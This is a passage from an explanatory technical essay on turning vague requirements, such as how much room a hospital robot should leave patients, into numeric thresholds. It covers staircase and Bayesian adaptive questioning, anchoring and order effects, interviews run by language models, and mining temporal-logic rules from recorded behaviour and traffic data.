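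Comparisons are easy to answer but can't locate a threshold on their own. A patient who always prefers the robot to pass farther away will choose three metres over two, even though both are far enough. Comparisons work better for trade-offs, such as whether she would rather have the robot pass at 50 centimetres with her medicine on time or at 90 centimetres ten minutes late. Drawing a whole satisfaction function is much harder, because the person has to judge every value at once.

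Having people stop a real robot as it approaches gives a distance directly, without asking them to estimate one in centimetres. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had 41 seated people do this. A humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked straight towards each person from 3.5 metres away, at 0.4 metres per second, and the person pressed a mouse button when it reached the edge of what felt comfortable. With its arms down, the robot came to rest an average of 62 centimetres away in a small room and 66 in a larger one, measured from its centre to the centre of the chair. But each person stopped the robot only once in each condition, so we can't tell from the data whether the same person would stop it at the same distance again.

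Correcting a default takes the least effort, but a busy manager may leave the 70 alone without agreeing with it. The way the engineer presents the default could affect whether she does. In *Toward Interface Defaults for Vague Modifiers in Natural Language Interfaces*, Hearst, Tory and Setlur showed 274 online participants bar charts of someone's grocery spending with a question such as "Which of my grocery expenses are high this month?" and had them choose the best answer from four displays. Across the questions, 56 percent chose the full chart with several top bars highlighted, and only 20 percent chose either display that hid the other bars. Participants could not change which bars were highlighted, so the study doesn't show how often people correct a bad cutoff. It suggests that they like to see a proposed cutoff next to the cases it leaves out. The engineer could offer the same comparison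 for the robot by letting the manager watch passes at 50 and 90 centimetres before she agrees to 70.

### The response curve

Yes-or-no judgments of single cases ask little of the person, and an engineer can turn them into a threshold with a response curve. A common choice is the logistic curve:

$$p(\text{yes at } x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(x-\theta)/s\big)}$$

Here *x* is the distance at which the robot passes, and θ is the threshold, now defined as the distance at which the person is equally likely to say yes or no. The width of the borderline zone depends on *s*. The probability of a yes climbs from 10 to 90 percent over a range of about 4.4 times *s*.

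Suppose a patient's threshold θ is 70 centimetres and her *s* is 10. She would say the robot is clear 12 percent of the time at 50 centimetres, 27 percent at 60, 73 percent at 80 and 88 percent at 90. If her *s* were 2, nearly all of that change would happen between 66 and 74 centimetres. The engineer should fit a separate curve to each person, so that inconsistency in one person's answers isn't mistaken for disagreement between people.

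The logistic curve assumes that more distance always makes a yes more likely. This is reasonable for clearance but wrong for some other quantities. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people walked towards a robot that moved to the side of a corridor at a set distance. Moving aside at 6 metres felt uncomfortably close, and moving at 10 metres confused some people, so the researchers chose 8. The robot's pause probably has two thresholds as well, since half a second is too short for "a couple of seconds" and ten seconds is too long. An engineer can multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

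$$p(\text{yes at } x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(x-\theta_1)/s_1\big)} \times \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big((x-\theta_2)/s_2\big)}$$

This needs twice as many fitted values, and therefore more questions.

Rating scales produce curves too, but somebody then has to decide which rating is good enough. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk past a humanoid robot at nine distances from 50 to 130 centimetres and rate their comfort from 1 to 7. Average comfort rose from 4.12 at 50 centimetres to 6.65 at 110, and from about 90 centimetres onwards an extra 10 made no reliable difference. They fitted the curve

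$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1-e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the height of the curve and σ is how gradually it rises. Because the rise is gradual, Neggers and colleagues found it hard to choose an acceptable distance from it. They used a rating of 6 as an example, which corresponds to 80 centimetres, and called that choice arbitrary. With a yes-or-no question, the person answering decides what is acceptable.

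The 80 centimetres is also measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person, so the gap between their edges was only about 36 centimetres. An engineer who entered 80 as the gap in the hospital robot's file would be asking for more than twice as much room.

### Choosing the next distance

In the method of constant stimuli, the researcher fixes the test distances in advance. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022) explain in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* that this covers the whole curve. It also uses many trials at distances where the answer is obvious, and trials with a real robot are slow. The 36 passes in Neggers and colleagues' experiment took half an hour, or about 50 seconds each, and a patient with a drip stand won't do that for long.

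Staircase methods concentrate the trials near the threshold. The robot passes closer after each yes and farther away after each no. If it starts at 120 centimetres and moves in steps of 20, a patient might say yes at 120, 100 and 80, no at 60, yes at 80 and no at 60 again. The distances then alternate around the point where she is equally likely to say yes or no, and averaging the turning points puts it at about 70 centimetres.

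An engineer may want a distance that the patient accepts more than half the time. The engineer can require two yeses in a row before moving the robot closer, while a single no still moves it away. The staircase then settles at the distance where the probability of two yeses in a row is one half, so *p*² = 0.5 and *p* is about 0.71. For the patient with a θ of 70 and an *s* of 10, that distance is about 79 centimetres.

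Bayesian adaptive methods use all the earlier answers and not just the last one. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* calls QUEST, by Watson and Pelli, the landmark method of this kind. QUEST works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability for each possible threshold.
2. It tests the person at the current best estimate.
3. It raises the probability of the thresholds that fit the answer and lowers the others.
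4. It repeats the last two steps with the new probabilities.

QUEST needs assumptions before it can start. In a test of people's sense of smell, *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* fixed the steepness of the curve, the chance of guessing correctly at one in three, and the rate of attention lapses at 1 percent, which left only the threshold to estimate. If an engineer assumes a steep curve for a patient who wavers a lot, the method will give too much weight to her stray answers and settle on a number too soon.

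A smell test also has right answers, whereas nobody can mark an answer of "clear" at 70 centimetres as right or wrong, so a patient who says yes to everything out of politeness looks just like one who needs very little room. The engineer can mix in passes that nobody would call clear, perhaps at 20 centimetres and very low speed, and set aside the answers of anyone who accepts them. This catches people who agree with everything but misses someone who politely accepts 60 centimetres when she would like 80.

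Later methods, which *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* traces from the staircase through QUEST, choose the question with the greatest expected information gain. This is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about the threshold, on average. For a yes-or-no answer with probability *p* of a yes, the uncertainty in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

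It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from asking about distance *x* is

$$\text{gain}(x) = H\big(p(\text{yes at }x)\big) - \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,H\big(p(\text{yes at }x\mid\theta)\big)$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable noise alone would make it if the engineer knew the threshold.

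Suppose the robot's clearance *d* is 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 metres, all equally likely, and the manager's answers are 90 percent reliable. The engineer could have the robot pass at 1.25 metres and ask the manager whether that counted as clear. Two of the four thresholds imply a yes, so the probability of a yes is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Noise in the answers accounts for *H*(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. At 0.75 metres, only one threshold implies a yes. The probability of a yes is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the uncertainty is 0.88 bits. The gain is then only 0.41 bits, so the engineer should ask about 1.25 metres first.

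If the manager says yes, the thresholds of 0.5 and 1.0 metres each get a weight of 0.25 × 0.9, and the other two each get 0.25 × 0.1. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives the new probabilities. Asking about 1.25 metres again would now gain only 0.21 bits, while asking about 0.75 metres would gain 0.53. Suppose she says no to that:

| Threshold | At the start | After "yes" at 1.25 m | After "no" at 0.75 m as well |
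|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 m | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 m | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 m | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

(Rounding makes the last column add up to 0.99.) Two answers have raised the probability of 1.0 metres from a quarter to three quarters.

Real answers are less reliable near the threshold. On the logistic curve, a manager with an *s* of half a metre would give the "right" answer only 62 percent of the time when the robot's passing distance differed from her threshold by 25 centimetres. Asking her about 1.25 metres would gain 0.18 bits instead of 0.53, so the engineer would need roughly three times as many questions to learn as much. At some point it makes more sense to accept that she has a wide borderline zone than to keep asking.

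### How the question changes the answer

All these methods assume that asking about a threshold doesn't change it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a counterexample in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether African countries' percentage share of United Nations membership was above or below that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 for those who had seen 10 and 45 for those who had seen 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

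Surveys of what people would pay for a public good have the same problem with starting points. In a study that Kahneman later described, visitors to a San Francisco science museum said how much they would give to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. Visitors who were given no starting amount offered $64 on average. Those first asked whether they would pay $5 offered an average of $20, and those first asked about $400 offered an average of $143.

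In both experiments the answers moved by about a third of the difference between the suggested numbers. If nurses are equally suggestible, proposing 50 centimetres to half of them and 90 to the other half would produce answers about 13 centimetres apart. That test is worth running because it measures how much the suggested number influenced people, though it doesn't show what they would have said without one. Leaving out the number removes the suggestion, but some people will then invent a figure.

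Yes-or-no questions can also anchor people, as the $5 and $400 questions did with the museum visitors. If an adaptive method starts everybody at 1.25 metres, that number may bias their later answers in the same direction. Starting some people at 0.75 metres and others at 1.75 gives slightly less information at first, but lets the engineer check for this bias.

The order of the cases also matters. In Neggers and colleagues' experiment, a robot passed participants at distances that first increased in steps of 10 centimetres and then decreased. Both series used the same distances, but average comfort was 6.19 in the widening series and 5.64 in the narrowing one. On the fitted curves, a rating of 6 corresponds to about 69 centimetres in the widening series and 90 in the narrowing one. This 21-centimetre difference is larger than many of the disagreements an engineer would be trying to measure.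 But everyone went through the widening series first, so boredom or growing impatience with the robot may account for part of the difference.

A series of small steps like this resembles the sorites paradox. *Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* describes two studies that ran a similar test with squares turning gradually from green to blue. People switched to the new colour word sooner, an effect the researchers call enhanced contrast. The studies had looked for the opposite effect, in which people go on saying "green" for a while. That might be expected if people treat neighbouring cases alike, as Graff's constraint requires. The robot results match the colour results, because people who had just had more room became dissatisfied sooner as the robot came closer.

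The usual remedy is to put the cases in random order, as Neggers and colleagues did with distances and speeds in a second experiment. This stops the contrast between passes from pushing all the answers in one direction. Each answer may still depend on the pass before it, though, which would make the borderline zone look wider than it is. Another option is to run the series in both directions and average the results, which gives about 80 centimetres here. A staircase is especially prone to this contrast effect because it usually starts with a run of narrowing passes. Engineers can run two staircases from opposite ends and switch between them at random, so the patient can't tell what is coming next.

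### Imagined, virtual and real robots

Testing a virtual robot is cheaper and safer than testing a real one, but people may want a different distance from a virtual robot than from a real one. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality. A clearance based on a headset study might therefore be too large. Patients would like the extra space, but the robot could get stuck in a two-metre corridor. In another experiment the paper cites, the difference in distance between virtual and real encounters shrank over time, so a practice session may help.

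A screen may be good enough for other questions. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues combined 34 studies and found that how human-like or socially present robots seemed, and how engaged people were, did not differ significantly between robots that were physically present and robots that were not. They did not include distance as an outcome. Being in the same room can also change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction) describes a study, with 22 people per group, in which people who met the robot in person were more likely to complete the tasks it prompted, including throwing books into a bin.

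Live tests have their own errors. In *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (2024), a physical robot took a second to halt after a person signalled it to stop, while the virtual robot halted almost at once. At the 0.4 metres per second of Gao and colleagues' robot, a one-second delay would add 40 centimetres of travel. Some people will signal early to allow for this and others won't. Recording the robot's position at both the signal and the final stop measures the extra travel, but doesn't show which position the person had in mind. Asking for a yes-or-no judgment after the robot has completed its pass avoids this problem.

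People also get used to robots. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites a study in which comfortable approach distances shrank over the first one or two sessions and then stayed roughly steady. It would be sensible to let nurses practise before measuring their thresholds, since they will meet the robot every day. But many visitors will only have a first session, so an engineer should use their first answers.

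### When the threshold depends on speed, place or person

So far *d* has been a single number, but people may want more room from a faster robot. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites studies that found this. Movement can also affect whether distance matters. In *Personal space of autonomous car's passengers sitting in the driver's seat* (2018), people judged whether the car should stop when a pedestrian was at various distances from it. The number of "stop" answers differed significantly between 0.2 metres and 3.6 metres when the car was moving at 15 kilometres per hour, but not when it was standing still.

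The engineer can replace the single threshold with a formula:

$$\theta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + \beta_2 o + u_i$$

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *o* is 1 when it overtakes someone and 0 when it meets them head-on, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much more or less room person *i* wants than the average person. The three βs are the same for everybody. Suppose a patient's threshold in head-on passes is 70 centimetres at 0.35 metres per second and 120 at 0.8. Each extra metre per second then adds 111 centimetres, so at an untested speed of 0.5 metres per second the formula predicts a threshold of 87 centimetres.

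The relationship may not be linear, however. In their second experiment, Neggers and colleagues used an industrial robot that passed 21 people at four speeds from 0.35 to 1.7 metres per second. Comfort generally fell as speed rose, but at distances over 80 centimetres people were less comfortable with the robot at its slowest speed than at 0.8 metres per second. They often had to wait for the slow robot to finish its run, which may have annoyed them. The researchers had asked how comfortable the pass was, and the answer can depend on more than distance, so "Was it clear of you?" is a narrower question.

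The same people gave an average comfort rating of 4.55 when the robot overtook them and 5.51 when it met them head-on. Part of this difference comes from speed, since the robot overtook only at the two highest speeds, but overtaking also scored lower than meeting head-on at the same speed. A hospital robot that comes up behind a patient probably needs a larger *d*, or should stay behind her.

The effect of place is harder to assess because the result depends on whether people press a stop button or answer a questionnaire. Gao and colleagues compared a room 2.5 metres wide with one 5 metres wide. Of the 41 participants, 36 said they felt more constrained by the robot's proximity in the small room, and comfort ratings were slightly lower there. But the distances at which people stopped the robot did not differ detectably between the rooms. An engineer who used only the stop button would conclude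 that room size hardly mattered, despite the difference in how people said they felt.

The robot's shape mattered more. When it held its arms straight out, 45 centimetres in front of its body, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres farther away than when its arms were down. Its hands were therefore 9 to 14 centimetres closer to them than the front of its body had been with its arms down. People seem to want much more room when the arms are out if the gap is measured from the robot's centre, but slightly less if it is measured from the robot's nearest part. The hospital has to test the robot with the load it will carry, whichever way it measures the gap.

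Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Neggers and colleagues' second experiment had 48 combinations of speed, distance, side and direction, and going through them once took each person 45 minutes. With a formula, an answer at one speed also helps predict answers at other speeds, and the engineer can use an adaptive method to choose the speed and distance together. The engineer can also start each new patient with the probabilities learned from earlier patients. This reduces the number of questions for a typical patient but increases it for someone who needs unusually much room, because her first few answers have to outweigh the expectation that she is like earlier patients.

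### Interviews run by language models

None of these methods helps a manager who answers "enough that nobody jumps", but a language model can ask a follow-up question. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2023, describes the best-known early test of this approach, called Generative Active Task Elicitation. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interviewed some of the 388 participants for up to five minutes about which news articles they liked, when stealing bread was acceptable, or what counted as a well-formed email address. The model then predicted how they would judge new cases. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles, labelled examples instead.

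Open-ended interview questions led to better predictions than the other methods for articles and email addresses, and did about as well as written descriptions for the moral cases. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. The interviews also didn't seem to change people's views much, since interviewed participants judged the test cases similarly to those who wrote a description. But with only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic, the study could have missed modest differences.

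GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how informative they would be. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, added that calculation. Their program has a language model suggest possible answers and questions, uses the model's probabilities to estimate each question's information gain, and asks the best one. They tested it on the game 20 Questions, where the player has to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. The success rates with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, were:

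| How the program chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote each question directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picked the question it judged most informative | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The program calculated the gain from the model's unfiltered guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| The program calculated the gain after discarding guesses that contradicted earlier answers | 93% | 86% | 64% |

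Calculating the gain without filtering the guesses was sometimes worse than not calculating it, because the model kept making guesses that earlier answers had ruled out. An interviewer with this fault could ask about 60 centimetres after the patient had rejected 70. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may make this mistake less often.

Choudhury and colleagues also show why an unpredictable answer isn't necessarily useful. You can't predict a stranger's favourite ice cream, but learning it tells you nothing about which films they like. Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer, without subtracting the noise, lowered GPT-4o's success with celebrities from 86 to 64 percent. On the ward, "Does the robot bother you?" could have the same problem if the answer depends mostly on how the patient slept.

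The method helped less with preferences than with the guessing game. After five multiple-choice questions, it led to somewhat better film recommendations than direct questioning did. A language model played the 200 film fans and also rated the recommendations. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) also used a simulated user, who answered up to ten questions from a model trained to ask them. If the user's profile didn't contain an answer, the simulator replied "No Preference". An interview on the ward should offer that reply too. Neither study shows how much effort it would take a person to answer the questions.

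To find a single distance, a short program can keep the table of probabilities and calculate exactly which pass to run next, without a language model. The model could handle the conversation by asking what "an arm's length" is for, or finding out that patients jump mainly when the robot comes from behind. The engineer would then know to add overtaking to the formula before running more passes. Unlike a simulated user, the manager may still have to see the robot move before she can answer.

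## Estimating thresholds from demonstrations and recorded behaviour

Porters have been pushing trolleys past patients in the same corridor for years. A ceiling camera could record how much room they leave and how long they wait after someone passes. An engineer could then estimate *d* and τ from the recordings without asking anyone, a method computer scientists call parameter mining.

### The strictest rule that fits

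Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, set out the method for STL. The engineer fixes the form of the rule and leaves blanks for the thresholds and times. A computer then finds all the values that make the rule true of every recording. For the robot's clearance, the rule is still

$$G_{[0,T]}\,(\mathit{dist} \ge d)$$

with *d* blank. Suppose the camera recorded five passes, and the smallest gaps were 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0 metres. The 0.9-metre pass satisfies the rule if *d* is 0.9 or less, the 1.1-metre pass if *d* is 1.1 or less, and so on, so all five satisfy it only if *d* is at most 0.9. A *d* of zero fits too, but it would let the robot touch people. The engineer therefore takes the strictest value that fits, which is the minimum of the five, 0.9 metres. In the same way, the strictest τ is the shortest wait on record.

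With several blanks there may be no single strictest answer. The manager never said how close a passer-by must come before the robot should wait, so the engineer could make that distance another blank, *r*:

$$G_{[0,T]}\,\big((\mathit{passed} \wedge \mathit{gap} < r) \rightarrow G_{[0,\tau]}\,(\mathit{speed} = 0)\big)$$

Here *gap* is how close the person came, and ∧ means "and". Suppose porters waited 3 seconds after someone passed at 0.6 metres, 2 seconds after someone passed at 1.0 metres, and half a second after someone passed at 1.5 metres. These rules all fit:

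| Wait for anyone who passes closer than | Longest wait that fits the recordings |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 3 s |
| 1.5 m | 2 s |
| No limit | 0.5 s |

Asarin and colleagues find such trade-offs by testing combinations of values, though someone still has to choose a row of the table. If a wait of 2 seconds fits, every shorter wait also fits, so the search can skip those. The search handled a rule with three blanks on a signal with 1,024 measurements, while their exact algebraic method couldn't finish within ten minutes on one with 32.

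Somebody also has to choose the form of the rule, and a bad choice can make the numbers useless. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) took 20 recorded paths around an obstacle in a corridor, ten on each side, and used a mining tool to fill in the numbers for several forms of rule. One form set upper and lower limits on both coordinates for the whole run, which draws a box around the paths. Any box that contains paths on both sides of the obstacle also contains the obstacle, so a robot could drive straight into the obstacle and still obey the rule.

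### Careless runs and missing bad ones

If a sixth porter hurries past someone at 0.3 metres, the strictest *d* that fits drops from 0.9 to 0.3, and the other five porters don't affect the result.

Engineers now often use a quantile instead of the minimum. In *Video2STL*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write down the order of events in a video of a task, then took the numbers, such as how close counts as "near", from successful robot runs. They used a high quantile, such as the 95th percentile, for quantities that should stay small and a low one for quantities that should stay large, like clearance, so that one extreme run would not decide the limit. This works better with many runs. The 10th percentile of the five passing distances is 0.98 metres, and adding the careless pass lowers it to 0.60. With a hundred recordings, one careless pass would barely change it.

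Even without careless runs, the strictest value may be a poor setting. The pass at 0.9 metres only just satisfies a *d* of 0.9, so a one-centimetre sensor error would turn it into a violation. Asarin and colleagues accept that a value well inside the range that fits may be safer, and suggest showing engineers the trade-off between a tight rule and a robust one.

The bigger problem is that good runs don't show the distance at which a pass becomes unacceptable. If all five passes were acceptable, the patients' limit could be 0.9 metres, 0.5 or anything lower. Setting *d* to 0.9 could leave the robot stuck in a two-metre corridor where 0.5 would let it through, even though 0.9 seems more cautious.

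Successful runs can also produce a limit that is too loose. One of Atasever and colleagues' robots had to stand a tall, narrow peg upright. From these runs, they calculated that a tilt of up to 15.9 degrees counted as upright, but the peg tips over at 11.8 degrees. Runs with such a large tilt may have passed because the simulator's own test for success counted a peg that the robot was still holding. Under the new rule, which required the robot to let go, the robot got the peg upright in 59 percent of attempts, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5 percent.

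Labelled bad runs help with this. If patients say that passes at 0.4 and 0.6 metres were too close, *d* must lie above 0.6 and need not exceed 0.9. Bad runs are especially useful for time limits. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with good and bad runs that contain the same events and differ only in a delay. For example, the robot might move off 2.5 seconds after someone passes in one run and 0.8 seconds after in another. If patients accept only the longer wait, τ lies between 0.8 and 2.5 seconds.

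But labels can conflict. Suppose a patient also rejects a pass at 1.3 metres, perhaps because the robot came from behind her. No value of *d* now fits all the labels. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) summarise a method for finding a rule that fits most of the examples. Here it would still put *d* between 0.6 and 0.9 metres and treat the pass at 1.3 metres as an exception. That may be right for *d*, but the engineer should look at the exception before discarding it, because it may show that the robot needs a separate rule for overtaking.

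A program can also choose which runs to have people label. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) describe a program that keeps a list of every rule that fits the labels so far, picks two, and asks about a run that one allows and the other forbids. Either answer eliminates at least one rule. When the program compared all the remaining rules, it identified all 36 target rules and needed on average fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten. A simulated teacher that never made a mistake supplied the labels, and the rules concerned only the order of events, not distances or durations. On the ward, this method could settle whether the robot should wait for everyone or only for people walking towards it, but not how long it should wait.

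Preferences between runs can't locate a threshold on their own, but they can show where extra room stops mattering. If she prefers a pass at 1.1 metres to one at 0.9 and doesn't mind whether the robot passes at 1.4 or 2.0, her satisfaction levels off somewhere between 0.9 and 1.4.

### Showing a rule and stating it

Demonstrations would be worth recording even if people were willing to answer questions, because people leave out much of what they mean when they state a rule. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025) measured this in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*. They showed 35 people eight pictures of red, green and blue objects packed in a box. The pictures all followed the same 12 rules, which the participants never saw. Each participant then arranged objects on a screen eight times, following whatever patterns they had noticed, and described those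 patterns in ordinary English. Finally, they learned PARCC, a formal language that can express relations such as "touches" and "is north of", and wrote their rules in it.

A program inferred each person's rules by finding those that held in all eight of their arrangements and discarding any with more than a 5 percent probability of holding by chance. It estimated that probability by scattering the objects at random. Suppose a rule is true of 80 percent of randomly placed objects, and a participant placed three objects of the relevant colour in each arrangement. All 24 would satisfy the rule by chance with probability 0.8<sup>24</sup>, or about 0.5 percent, so the program keeps the rule. If the rule is true of 90 percent of randomly placed objects, the probability is 8 percent and the program drops it.

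The share of participants whose rules included each of the original 12 was:

| Kind of rule | Inferred from arrangements | Written in English | Written in PARCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour lies north or east of which | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| Objects touch another of the same colour | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| Objects sit in a corner formed by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| Objects are inside the box | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

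Averaged over the 12 rules, the figure is 92 percent for the arrangements, 61 percent for English and 28 percent for PARCC. The PARCC figure is low partly because people had only just learned the language. The English figures for the box are more informative. Most people put the objects in the box, but almost nobody wrote that they belonged there, presumably because it seemed too obvious. A ward manager might likewise never mention that the robot mustn't block a door.

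People also used the same words for different arrangements. Some wrote that objects of one colour were "clustering" around a corner of the box. Some of them always placed the objects against the walls that form the corner, while others only put them nearby. An engineer would need to watch the demonstrations, not just read the descriptions, to see that these people were following two different rules.

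The study doesn't show that demonstrations can supply a number. PARCC can't express distances, so it can record that an object touches the wall but not how far from a corner an object can be and still count as "around a corner". The participants were copying patterns that the researchers had designed. When the program generated a new arrangement from rules inferred from their demonstrations, they agreed that it matched those demonstrations. They disagreed when the program used the rules they had written in PARCC. Nobody asked them whether the arrangement was a good way to pack a box.

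### Traffic law and the behaviour of drivers

The most detailed attempt to get numbers from behaviour concerns Chinese traffic regulations. A driver changing lanes may not "impede" vehicles in the other lane, and a turning vehicle may not "interfere" with one going straight on. *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor meant to alert a self-driving vehicle when it breaks such rules. The study used drone recordings of 53,761 vehicles on four highways, along with recordings from four urban intersections.

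The researchers set some thresholds directly from counts. For example, drivers may not drive on the line between lanes, but they have to cross it to change lanes. In 99 percent of 1,753 complete lane changes, the vehicle was on the line for no more than 6 seconds, so the researchers made 6 seconds the limit.

"Impede" was harder to define because it depends on the other driver. Yu and colleagues decided that a lane change impedes the vehicle behind if that vehicle brakes noticeably or swerves. For braking, they took a threshold of 0.7 metres per second squared from a UN regulation on brake lights. For swerving, they measured how far vehicles wander while keeping to their lane. Two standard deviations either side of the average gave a zone from 0.58 metres on one side of the lane's centre to 0.37 metres on the other. They counted a lane change as impeding the vehicle behind if that vehicle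 left this zone during the change.

The sideways limit therefore came from cars that were not involved in a lane change. This is a reasonable way to define normal wandering, but it oddly counts a half-metre drift as interference in one direction and not in the other. If the positions follow a bell curve, about 5 percent of them also fall outside the zone when nobody is interfering.

The researchers then discarded cases in which the vehicle behind was already braking, was already outside the zone or left its lane. Of the 767 that remained, 33 showed clear interference. The researchers fitted a line that gives the smallest acceptable gap for each difference in speed. The gap is 13.6 metres when both vehicles travel at the same speed and 30.6 metres when the one changing lanes is 5 metres per second slower.

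No line separated the good lane changes from the bad ones, because some drivers braked for a large gap and others ignored a small one. The line Yu and colleagues chose wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed 8 real violations. For turns at intersections, they chose a minimum time difference of 3.4 seconds, which wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 violations. They had said that a monitor for enforcement should avoid false accusations, yet they accepted a false-positive rate of 24 percent for lane changes, compared with 6 percent for turns. They could count each threshold's errors from the driving data, but they had to decide for themselves how bad a false accusation is compared with a missed violation.

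They add that the slope of the lane-change line is also 3.4 seconds and say that this is no coincidence. The evidence for this is thin, since a different tolerance for false accusations would have changed either number.

One article in the regulations does give a number, requiring a vehicle travelling below 100 kilometres per hour on a highway to stay at least 50 metres behind the one in front. In the recordings, 84 percent of the vehicles that the monitor checked broke this rule, mostly because of congestion. If the article had said only "a sufficient distance", a threshold chosen so that most of these drivers complied would have been well below 50 metres.

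### What people do and what they would accept

That result illustrates the main objection to all these methods, which is that behaviour shows what people do, not what they think is right or would accept from a machine. Tesla's rolling stop also matched what most drivers do, but the company had to remove it.

Yu and colleagues defend following the majority by arguing that it is hard to persuade drivers they have broken the law if nearly everyone drives the same way. This is a fair point about fining people, but it is weaker for a self-driving vehicle, which can keep to a stricter limit without being persuaded.

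The distances recorded on the ward reflect both the porters' judgment and their circumstances. A porter who passes a patient at 55 centimetres may think that is enough room, or may be late or have a bed on the other side. The patient also had no say in the distance. Yu and colleagues' method is better here because it uses the other driver's reaction. But a driver can be frightened without braking, and a patient on crutches may want to move aside and be unable to.

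People may also want a machine to behave differently from a person. A porter can say "excuse me" and notice that a patient is unsteady. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a study of how people choose between pairs of driving clips. In one pair, a car either stays behind a slow driver or overtakes, both legally. To prefer overtaking, people must trust the car to get back into its lane. A patient may similarly want the robot to keep well clear of her because she doubts its steering, and her preference could change once she has seen it work for a month. The distances that porters keep contain no information about these doubts or how they might change.

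Filtering the recordings removes unusual behaviour, such as the single pass at 0.3 metres, but not bad behaviour that is common. If most porters pass too close because the corridor is narrow, a filter for outliers will discard the porter who waited for the patient to go by. On the Chinese highways, it would have discarded the drivers who kept 50 metres. Atasever and colleagues tested their rules on successful runs they had set aside, and all seven rules passed in the one task for which they report the outcome. This shows that the rules describe successful runs consistently, but the peg's tolerance also came from successful runs.

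Filtering by consequences makes more sense than filtering by distance. The engineer could leave out passes where the patient stopped, stepped back or grabbed the rail, and then look at the distances in the remaining passes. This removes bad behaviour even when it is common, as long as the patient reacts in a way the camera can record.

The other reply is to show people the inferred number and let them correct it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check such rules. Each of 62 participants saw STL rules for a simple game of capture the flag in three formats (formulas, English translations and decision trees) and judged whether each rule guaranteed that the blue team would win. On average they were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule would have scored about 50 percent.

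Participants tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Presenting the rules in English or as trees made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described such rules as easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

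A ward manager checking a single distance has an easier task than these participants, who had to work out every plan that a rule allowed. But their tendency to approve is a good reason not to treat her signature under "0.9 metres" as an endorsement. She could instead review the results of using that number, as participants in the object-placement study did when they compared two finished arrangements.

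The manager should also be able to say that the number isn't what matters to her. In *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026), a nurse tells a robot to collect medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the hallway, it should not go to the room first. The system removes steps that seem unnecessary, lets the user put them back, and asks whether the user cares about an action or only about its result. It deals with steps rather than distances, but the same question works for both. The manager may not care about 0.9 metres as long as nobody has to step aside, and the engineer can then test whether anyone does.

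The engineer can also include a few bad numbers in the review, just as a yes-or-no test includes obviously close passes. If she and several patients watch passes at 0.9 and 0.3 metres and reject only the closer one, the engineer has some evidence that 0.9 is acceptable for this robot. The engineer can then record that the number came from the porters and that the patients accepted it.

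## Taking thresholds from law, court decisions and safety standards

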